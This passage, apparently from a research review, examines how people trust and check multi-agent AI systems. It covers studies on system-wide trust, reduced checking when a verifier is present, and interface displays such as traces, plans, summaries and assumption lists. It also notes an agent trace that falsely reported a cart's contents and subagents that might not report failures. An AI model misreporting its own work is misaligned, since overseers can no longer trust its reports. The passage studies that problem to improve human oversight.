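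The value of an agent's assurance also depends on what the agent checked. If the orchestrator repeats the first subagent's "$9.50", the manager still has only one observation, passed through two agents. If the orchestrator opens C's page and reads the price again, she has two, though a second reading by the same model may repeat the first mistake. Likewise, an attestation service adds evidence if it inspects the page, but if it inspects only the subagent's account of the page, it mostly confirms that the account exists.

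A sound report would also include a line on any missing data, such as "Four of five supplier pages loaded; no price for E." That line can be wrong, but the manager can test it, and she would notice if it were missing from a report that normally has one. If a saved copy of each page were attached, she could check a price without trusting either agent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which they call contract-first decomposition. An agent should delegate a subtask only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise divide it until the parts are small enough to check. Reading one price from one page, in a stated currency and for a stated quantity, would qualify, but "Research the suppliers" would not. The rule would have prevented the euro error and D's missing discount if the orchestrator had remembered to state the currency and the quantity.

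Splitting a task into smaller parts can mean more agents and more hand-offs, and so more places for a constraint or a warning to get lost. The result can still be wrong when every part is correct, so someone has to compare the finished table with the original request. In this chain, only the orchestrator and the manager have seen that request.

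## Do users judge each agent separately, and do they check less when another agent checks?

When the invoice arrives, the purchasing manager learns that supplier C charges in euros. If her trust is component-specific, she concludes that one subagent misreads web pages, but she still trusts the chain's arithmetic. If her trust is system-wide, she judges the agents as one unit and starts to doubt the arithmetic too, even though it was correct. System-wide trust could also have misled her earlier, if thirty tables with correct sums had convinced her that the chain reads prices well.

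Some developers add a verifier, an agent that reviews the other agents' work before the user sees it. People often put less effort into a task when they share it with a human colleague, and users may likewise check less when a verifier is also checking.

### One bad aid among several

John Lee and Neville Moray simulated a pasteurisation plant in which one of three subsystems sometimes failed. They found component-specific trust, meaning that people's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others (recounted in Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*).

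Later experiments, many of them with aircraft gauges, mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges while tracking a target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to blend their experience of both into a single estimate for the whole system. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) found that an unreliable aid affected how people treated another aid that never made a mistake.

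Two aids may be too few to show a general habit, so Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but how often they agreed with each aid suggested that they still largely judged the aids as a group.

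*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70% of the time and either raised false alarms or missed failures, while the other seven were always right. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven accurate aids, but false alarms had a larger effect. They made people less willing to act on the other aids' alarms and less willing to leave a gauge alone when its aid gave no alarm. Many of the hidden faults in a delegation chain are misses, such as the subagent's failure to mention supplier E. If the result carries over, discovering such an omission would reduce trust in the other agents less than a false warning would, even if the omission did far more harm.

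A study of drones comes closer to the situation of a user with several agents. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four drones, each with software that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although these were always correct. They also verified the software's classifications more often and spent longer doing so, yet were less accurate. The same researchers studied the problem again, along with ways to reduce it, in *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (2023). Making the drones look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues describe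 a 2018 experiment in which it still spread when the four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape.

The spread of distrust from one aid to others is usually treated as an error. It was one in these experiments, because the designers had made the good aids perfect, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who sees one of four similar drones fail has some reason to doubt the other three until those have built up their own records. The same doubt is more reasonable in a chain whose subagents may all run on one model. Subagents also depend on each other's work, so the manager should distrust the total for supplier C even though the subagent that calculated it multiplied correctly.

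People can tell reliable aids from unreliable ones to some extent. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had participants work with two aids in a simulated search of an office building. Participants adjusted their trust to each aid's actual reliability, but the other aid's reliability biased their judgement. The strength and direction of this bias depended on whether they believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

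### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether separate voices would help people track each assistant's reliability separately. In a simulated smart-home app, 82 students set the lights in four rooms. For each room, they could move a slider or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in all four rooms for 12 rounds. In the next 48, it succeeded only 60% of the time in the living room but still worked perfectly in the other rooms.

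Trust ratings ran from 0 to 100, and use is the share of rounds in which people left a room to its assistant. The figures for the good rooms average the three:

| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in good rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
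| Use of good rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust in the good rooms changed too, rising rather than falling. Lopez and colleagues take this as a sign of system-wide trust, but people who judged the house as one unit should have trusted every room less. Participants seem to have compared the rooms, so the good ones looked better next to a bad one.

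Lopez and colleagues consider another explanation, that people with one voice were learning how reliable the good rooms were. That would fit these people's initial trust ratings, which at about 46 were low for automation that had never failed. But the good rooms were just as reliable with four voices, and trust in them didn't rise.

The assistants' admissions of failure may also have mattered. Whenever the living-room lights went wrong, the assistant said it had been unable to adjust them correctly. An assistant that admits its failures is more believable when it reports success. With one voice, that credibility would extend to every room, but with four, only the living room's assistant had ever admitted a failure. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an orchestrator that reports one subagent's failure could raise trust in everything else it reports. That added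 trust would be deserved only if the other subagents reported their failures to the orchestrator just as openly.

The number of voices had no significant effect on use, and Lopez and colleagues conclude that the design changed what people thought more than what they did. But average use of the good rooms rose by about half with one voice and stayed flat with four, much as trust did, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

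It was also unusual in having no time limit, no second task and no penalty for mistakes. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people in many earlier experiments may have had little choice but to treat the aids alike, because they had to hurry or do two things at once. Experience may also matter. Most of these studies gave people less than an hour with a system, while Lee and Moray's participants, who did form separate judgments, used theirs over several days.

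### Can a good record spread too?

Most of this research examines how one component's failure affects users' trust in the others. But when users assume alignment, one agent's good performance may lead them to trust another that performs poorly.

Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, studied how trust spreads from one device to another after a success. In their online study, 600 people watched an animated video of a self-driving car parking without hitting anything. Before and after the video, participants rated their trust in a second device they had not yet seen perform, either a truck that would also park or a drone that would carry luggage through a city. Trust in the second device rose after the car's success, by about as much for the drone as for the truck.

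Some participants saw a cartoon agent in charge of each device. General trust rose less when the car and the second device had different agents than when one agent moved from the car to the second device, but neither arrangement differed significantly from having no agent. The agents also made no significant difference to whether participants expected the second device to succeed at its task.

The study by Okuoka and colleagues is direct evidence that watching one device succeed can raise trust in a different one. However, every participant watched a success, so the study had no comparison group to show how much ratings rise when people simply answer the same questions again. It also didn't check whether participants understood that the devices were different. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, since a car that parks well is modest evidence that self-driving trucks can too.

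If people do blend the aids into one estimate, the gauge experiments also imply that a reliable aid raises trust in an unreliable one. Suppose one aid is right 70% of the time and another is always right. Someone who weights both records equally will estimate 85% for each, underrating the good aid and overrating the bad one by 15 points. With seven perfect aids and one that is right 70% of the time, the blended estimate is about 96%, which is only 4 points too low for the good aids but 26 too high for the bad one. Blending in a large system would thus barely reduce trust in good agents, while almost completely hiding a weak one.

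People probably don't weigh successes and failures equally, though. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a failure lowered trust nearly three times as much as a success raised it. In the smart-home study, trust in the living-room lights fell by more than 20 points even though the three other devices worked perfectly, whether the system had one voice or four.

Those participants were told which room had failed each time. The manager usually isn't told about failures, so she has none to lower her trust in the subagent that reads web pages, and the chain's correct sums may well raise it. This is plausible, but neither the smart-home study nor Okuoka and colleagues' tested a component whose failures stayed hidden. Lopez and colleagues also point out that whether people think of a system as having parts depends on what its interface shows them, not on how complex the software is. A manager who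 sees only a finished table may therefore trust or distrust the system as a whole.

### Two people, one task

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second component that does the same job. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if human inspectors each find 70% of faults independently of the others, two together find 91% and three find 97.3%. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) challenged this reasoning because a person's effort can depend on how reliable they believe the other checkers are. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

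*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in the flight experiment with 144 students mentioned earlier. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only about 10%, so a partner could have reduced misses substantially. Loafing may be one reason this didn't happen, but the second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, and the researchers did not measure how closely each person watched the instruments.

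Later experiments did measure checking. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and could verify an automated system's decisions by clicking to open the raw readings. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, told some participants that a second person was monitoring the same system. These participants checked less than those who worked alone. In the 2013 experiment, with 46 participants, they were also more likely to miss a surprise failure.

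In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether two people together check more than one person alone, using 36 people and 144 automated decisions. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while people with a partner each checked 85. Between them, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

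The researchers conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but judging by their averages, the loss was smaller. Two people checking independently, each as much as a solo participant, would have covered about 137 decisions, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the expected gain. The pairs' advantage may have fallen short of statistical significance partly because so few people took part. However, it was largest at the start and had almost vanished for most of the later part of the 48-minute session, as solo participants checked more and those with partners checked slightly less.

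The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could show how much people checked but not how many failures they would catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined result of each pair was no better than one person's. The loss disappeared among participants who expected feedback on their individual performance. This suggests that people put in less effort when nobody can tell who did the checking, and it makes distraction by a partner a less likely cause.

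Adding checkers could make a system less safe. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied the security of nuclear facilities. If loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% with each person added, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

### Checking after a reliable partner

These partners all watched the same system at the same time. In a chain, a verifier finishes before the user starts, and the user may know that it has approved the work. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied such a sequence with a robot as the first checker.

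The study's 42 participants looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed 5 of the last 24.

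People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered about the same area, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt for the task. The researchers think people in the robot group looked at the boards less attentively, which would be another case of people looking at something without taking it in.

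The evidence is weak because it rests on five defects, and the reported result would narrowly miss significance on a two-sided test. The drop may also have nothing to do with loafing, because people are worse at finding things that are rare, and the robot group met no unmarked defects until the last quarter. A user checking after a good verifier would have the same difficulty whether the cause is loafing or rarity, since the verifier leaves few faults to find.

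The robot still improved the overall result. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people found an average of 3.3 of the other five. Assuming they kept its correct marks, fewer than 2% of defects got through, compared with about 20% for people working alone. Because people searched less attentively, they missed about one more defect out of the 96. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier robot study, in which people filled gift bags, that found no loss of output.

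Cymek's 2024 paper provides the best evidence against a large drop in checking when someone else also checks. In each of its two experiments, about 60 people searched images for a rare target, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, second inspectors didn't see what the first had marked. They worked no less hard than people searching alone, and pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for individuals.

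In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The researcher had scripted these marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stop. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds people spent when working alone. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of nine targets on average, almost as many as the 3.21 people found alone, while pairs found about six.

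The results may differ partly because the partners failed in different ways. In the 2024 experiment, all the marks disappeared, and second inspectors had 80 images in which to notice. Cymek thinks this explains why they searched slightly more of the image near the end. The robot missed five defects but correctly marked 19 others, so its failure was much harder to spot. An AI verifier that misses an occasional fault would behave more like the robot.

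Workload may matter too. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked far less, though pairs still found more defects than people working alone. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. So people are most likely to check less when they are busy and have seen that their partner is reliable.

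None of these experiments used a language model as the verifier, so the effect on users' checking could be smaller or larger than in the experiments. People loaf partly because nobody can tell their contribution from a colleague's, but a manager who places an order has no colleague to share the blame, which might keep her careful. However, Skitka's students followed more wrong instructions when they felt that an automated aid had taken over responsibility, and software may encourage that feeling.

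### What a second checker adds

Suppose the manager catches 80% of faults when she works alone, and the developer adds a verifier that also catches 80%. If both keep to that rate and err independently, they should miss only 4% of faults. The share they actually miss is

(1 − *v*) × (1 − *h*),

where *v* is the share of faults that the verifier catches and *h* is the share of the remaining faults that the manager catches.

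| Verifier catches | Manager catches, of what is left | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% |
| 80% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 40% | 12% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% |

If the manager's rate falls to 40% and the two still err independently, they miss 12% of faults, which is three times the expected share but less than the 20% she would miss alone. A fall by half is pessimistic, since people who shared the task in the 2018 experiment found 25% fewer failures, and those in the robot study found about 22% fewer defects. If her rate fell from 80% to 60%, they would miss 8%. But if the verifier catches only 60% of faults and her rate falls to 40%, they miss 24%, which is more than she would miss without it.

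The row with 0% shows the case where the manager catches only faults that the verifier also catches. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, 80 are wrong sums and 20 are prices in the wrong currency. The verifier recalculates every total and finds all the wrong sums. The manager recalculates some totals and finds half of the wrong sums, but never opens a supplier's website. She has caught 40% of all faults, but the verifier had already found all of them. Together they miss the 20 currency errors, which is as many faults as she would have missed alone at her original rate.

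A verifier could also miss the same faults as the agents it checks, especially if it runs on the same model or receives only the orchestrator's instructions. An agent checking its own work, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, is probably even less independent.

Checking less can still be sensible after a verifier has checked. In the earlier example of a ten-step chain, 18.3% of runs were faulty, and a $30 review that caught half of them saved about $46 in losses. If a verifier catches 80% of the faulty runs first, only 3.7% of runs remain faulty and the same review saves about $9, so the user should skip it. But if the verifier catches none of the faults that occur, the review still saves about $46. The user therefore needs to know what share of faults of this kind the verifier catches. She can't learn much about that from its approval of her last thirty tables, because she doesn't know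 how many of them contained a fault.

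## Does showing users the intermediate steps help them catch errors?

The purchasing manager can't judge the agents, or a verifier, from a finished table, so an obvious remedy is to show her how they produced it. People who build multi-agent systems also favour this but disagree about what it involves. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed early adopters whose ideas of transparency ranged from reproducing a result or debugging a fault to auditing the agents and setting boundaries for them. A user deciding whether to place an order only needs the display to make a wrong result look different from a right one.

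### What each kind of display could expose

An interface can show five kinds of information about a run, and each would help with different faults in the supplier comparison:

| What the interface shows | A fault it could expose | A fault it would probably leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | The orchestrator takes "cost" to mean price without freight | The euro error, which hasn't happened yet |
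| Progress during the run | E's page fails to load, while there is still time to try again | The missing quantity in the instruction about D |
| The full trace | Nearly all of them, if it includes the instructions and pictures of the pages | Anything the manager doesn't get round to reading |
| A summary of the steps | A missing step, such as looking up freight | The euro error, because "Collected prices from supplier websites" is true |
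| The assumptions the agents made | The table leaves out freight, or treats every price as dollars | An assumption that no agent noticed making |

Of the five, only the full trace is likely to contain evidence other than the system's own statements, such as a screenshot showing the euro sign on C's page.

### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

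In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts were wrong, including ten of twelve for the aquarium. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

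A trace can itself be wrong. In one of the pizza orders, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the trace listed the pizza and both sides as being in the cart. The participant read the trace and believed it, but the cart contained only two of the three items.

Many participants concentrated on the final result, and some opened the trace only if something in the result looked wrong. This saves time, but it gives them no reason to open the trace when a defect doesn't show in the result. Participants also found the traces long and repetitive. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily, most of whom had the same complaint. Ten of them often watched an agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly described traces as illegible, and one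 person without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

Making each step easier to open doesn't by itself keep users checking. In the study of the AMBIPOM prototype, He and colleagues made every intermediate output available with one click, but participants still checked less as the session went on.

### Plans that look right

A plan is much shorter than a trace, and the user sees it before anything has gone wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how much it helps to involve people in planning and in execution. Their 248 online participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model.

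The study had four groups of about sixty participants. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution.

The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only about 13% distrusted the flawed ones. Letting people edit didn't help overall. In every group, trust in the plan matched its quality about half the time, roughly the rate expected if people trusted nearly every plan. The researchers suggest that the plans were too plausible, since each had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request.

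Their measure is somewhat unfair to participants because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The flawed plan for the credit card task still produced the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The measure also counts trust in the sound plan for a trip to Japan as correct, although only 6% of automatic runs succeeded. The agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, which nobody could have predicted from the plan.

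The share of correct results shows more clearly where involvement helped:

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped the second. Some people spotted this and split the step. The alarm plan had nothing to fix, and people who edited it tended to make it worse. Approving each action made a clear difference only for the trip, where the unsuitable itinerary appeared on the screen. Even then, more than three quarters of participants ended up with a wrong result.

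Involvement also took more mental effort and made people less confident. It had no significant effect on their general trust in the agent, and people in all four groups correctly judged whether to trust the execution about 65% of the time.

Claude Code users, who reject 39% of the plans they see, seem much more critical. They know their own projects and what they want from them, whereas these participants were doing tasks that a researcher had written. The purchasing manager is more like the programmers. She would probably notice if a plan ignored freight, because she pays for it. But errors like the euro one can still occur when the plan is sound. Of the experiment's 717 runs with a sound plan, 235 (33%) ended in a wrong result, though a current model would surely do better.

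### Progress messages and unearned trust

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) studied progress messages from a voice assistant with 45 employees of an automotive company. Participants sat in a mock-up of a car and asked the assistant to do tasks with several steps, such as navigating to a contact whose address was in an email and adding a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version worked silently and then reported the result. The other announced its steps and findings along the way, for example that it had found the contact. Each participant used both versions, sometimes while also keeping a simulated car in its lane.

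People trusted the version that sent more messages more, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, roughly 65% of people trusted it more. They also found it less demanding and thought it was much faster, although both versions took the same time, either 26 or 45 seconds.

Participants' trust may have risen in the same way. The researchers had scripted both versions to perform equally well, so the extra trust had no basis in performance. They had also told participants the study was about how the assistant delivers feedback, not how well the AI performs. They didn't measure whether anyone could catch an error.

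The version that gives progress messages may still deserve more trust, because a driver who hears the contact's name can object if it is the wrong person. This makes the system safer only if drivers do object. Researchers could test whether they do by making the assistant pick the wrong contact on some trips and counting the objections. Until someone does this, the higher ratings are evidence that people like progress messages, which is a good reason for a car company to add them, but not evidence that the messages help drivers catch errors.

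In interviews, participants said they wanted detailed messages at first and fewer once the system had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This would greatly reduce how much users have to listen to. But a system with silent defects also seems reliable, so its users would then get less detail. The system also couldn't restore the detail for an ambiguous request if it hadn't detected the ambiguity.

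### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Summaries are meant to keep the useful parts of a trace and drop the rest. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summary designs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design gave a short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated the agent's assumptions. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also consult the full trace.

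| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did worst on wrong answers when they saw the flowchart, which gives the most information about the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." It may well have been, but a reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer. The manager's table is wrong even though visiting each supplier's website, noting the price and multiplying by the quantity is a reasonable way to make it.

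The numbers make the ranking of the designs look more certain than it is. People used each design on a different set of three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to catch. They also spent about two minutes longer with the specification, partly because they went back to the full trace more often, and that extra reading may have helped them more than the list did. Some complained that the specification presented facts without their context, but this may have been useful if it led them to look at the evidence.

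### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of these designs into one interface. It listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to highlighted passages in the trace and on the screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant that the result contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that this was unclear. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

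They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful gain. The published averages are detailed enough to work out the counts behind these percentages, and they make the result look worse:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
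| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. Accuracy was slightly higher with the other interface only because they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

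The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were clearly less confident than people who accepted a right one. That doubt might lead a manager to check again before she orders. With the new interface, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The rise in confidence after accepting a wrong answer rests on only 11 judgements with each interface, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The confidence interval for the time saved when people caught an error includes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also leave open whether the extra confidence would lead to worse decisions.

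The researchers suspect that the green ticks misled users. They wrote the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, a highly visible tick marked that requirement as met. This was a fair imitation of a real product, which would also have to rely on the agent's account unless another program checked the work.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine of the 12 went over calculations and four compared the text with the screenshots, but participants missed errors elsewhere in the process. One trusted the agent to have searched completely but said they "can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

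### Stating what the user never specified

Participants in these studies particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and two people in the second study used them to find errors. A tick beside a requirement encourages users to agree, but they can check an assumption such as "Assumed that you are not a Washington resident" against what they know about themselves, which no evidence in the trace could settle for them.

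Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat in which a second model reads the agent's trace as it grows. The panel lists choices that the user's request left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck needs, and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people, all at a large technology company, used an agent with and without Sidecar, half of them to make short videos and half to build small web applications. Six said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said that without Sidecar, they first understood what the agent was doing when they saw the finished screen.

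That is encouraging because no subagent can report this kind of fault. If the orchestrator's panel showed "Cost: unit price only, freight excluded", the manager could correct it in seconds. But the evidence comes from interviews about open-ended tasks with no right answer, so it can't show what share of unwanted decisions people caught. Participants also found working with Sidecar more mentally demanding, with a median rating of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without it. Many watched the panel instead of the code in the main chat, so they may have been more likely to miss errors that the panel didn't show.

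The level of detail also mattered. One designer saw several gaps in an algorithm but had deliberately left such things to the agent, and wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. Assumptions are useful to show when they concern something the user knows or cares about more than the agent does. The manager can say whether freight counts, but she can say little about how a subagent parses a web page, even though the euro sign was lost at that step.

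An agent can also list only the assumptions it has identified. The first subagent could report that it had assumed dollars only if it had identified the currency as uncertain. When the new interface in the third study listed few or no assumptions, two participants suspected that some were missing. Their suspicion was reasonable, but most people will probably take a short list as a sign that the agent assumed little.

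### Graphs of goals and agents

Other designs try to make a whole chain visible without making the user read it. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes one that separates goals from tasks. A goal is a state the user wants, such as holding a confirmed ticket for under $400, and a task is a procedure for reaching it. The system turns a request into a hierarchy of goals, which the user can correct before work starts, and gives each goal conditions that a program can test. During the run, an automated verifier checks the results against these conditions. If two goals conflict, such as catching a flight and seeing an evening show, the user can open a graph of the agents involved and choose a fix.

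In the supplier comparison, the verifier could test for "a dollar price for each of A, B, C, D and E", and it should flag the missing supplier. But it would probably pass C, because "$9.50" looks like a dollar price. Zhou wants the details of how agents achieved a goal to stay hidden once they have achieved it. That keeps the display simple, but when the verifier is wrong, it also hides the evidence of the mistake.

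The verifier also gives each goal a score,

*S* = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + *λ* × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints),

where hard constraints are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and *λ* is the weight of the preferences. Suppose the five prices are hard constraints and the manager has two preferences about the layout. A table without E that satisfies both preferences scores 0.8 + *λ*, while a complete table that satisfies neither scores 1. If *λ* is above 0.2, the incomplete table gets the higher score. OrchVis also reports whether each goal is achieved, yes or no, and for this fault that is the more useful signal.

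Zhou describes a design and leaves user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch more errors. *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding and correcting failures in multi-agent workflows, with a design based on interviews with 12 practitioners. Interviews can show what people find lacking in their current tools, but only an experiment with known errors can show whether a new tool provides it. *Who Did What?* (Rapp, Feick and colleagues, 2026) presents avatars that show which agent contributed to an answer. These would at least tell the manager that a second subagent exists and might help her keep a separate record for each, but showing which agent supplied a price doesn't make the price more likely to be right.

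### When a display informs

Showing users the steps may still help them catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared one way of showing the steps with another, and no group judged the final answer without seeing any steps. People who caught 13 of 24 errors with a trace might have caught fewer without one, although many of them redid the task in the browser, which they could have done without the trace. In the Japan trip task, people who saw each action got the right result about four times as often as people who didn't, but they could also correct the action.

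But displays can make people feel better about a result without helping them judge it. Progress messages raised trust in an assistant that was no more reliable, and neat lists raised confidence in wrong answers. In a qualitative study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, Pareek, Govers and Kollerup examined which cues people take as signs of transparency and trustworthiness. Participants used five interfaces to multi-agent language models for information-seeking and logical reasoning. The ideal amount of visibility varied with the task, the interface, and the person's expertise and general trust in AI. But the cues people trust can look the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so people's preferences are a poor guide to which displays help them catch errors.

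This suggests testing a display by asking whether it would look different if the result were wrong. "Collected prices from supplier websites" would look the same despite the euro error, and so would a green tick that depends on the agent's own report. A clipping from C's page would look different. So would a space reserved for information the agent was supposed to find, because it stays empty if the agent finds nothing. Participants in the second study asked for such a space, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other designs gave an impression of confidence.

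A better display for the purchasing manager could be a small table with a row for each supplier she named, a clipping beside each price, and a line explaining that cost excludes freight. She would still have to look at the clippings, and she might stop doing so after thirty tables in which every clipping matched its price.

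## What makes users check better?

Clippings beside each price help the purchasing manager only if she keeps looking at them. To encourage this, her employer or the tool's developer could train her, hold her accountable for the check, have her think before she sees the result, flag doubtful figures, plant errors for her to find, or ask for her approval less often. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms or in tasks where people check single answers from an AI.

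The experiments measured how much people trust a system, how much they check it, and how many errors they catch. An intervention can change one of these without changing the others.

| Measure | Trust | Amount of checking | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | Not reported | More, for the function that failed | More of the same kind |
| Explaining automation bias | Not reported | Not reported | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors |
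| Accountability | No clear change | More willingness to check | Mixed results |
| Thinking before accepting the AI's answer | Lower | Required by the design | More in some studies, none in others |
| Uncertainty cues | Depends on how people check | Probably more | More with some wordings |

### Training with real failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared hearing about an aid's failures with experiencing them. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On a second day, they were warned that the aid could fail and then practised with it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten practice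 faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had found. For the other half, it caught all ten.

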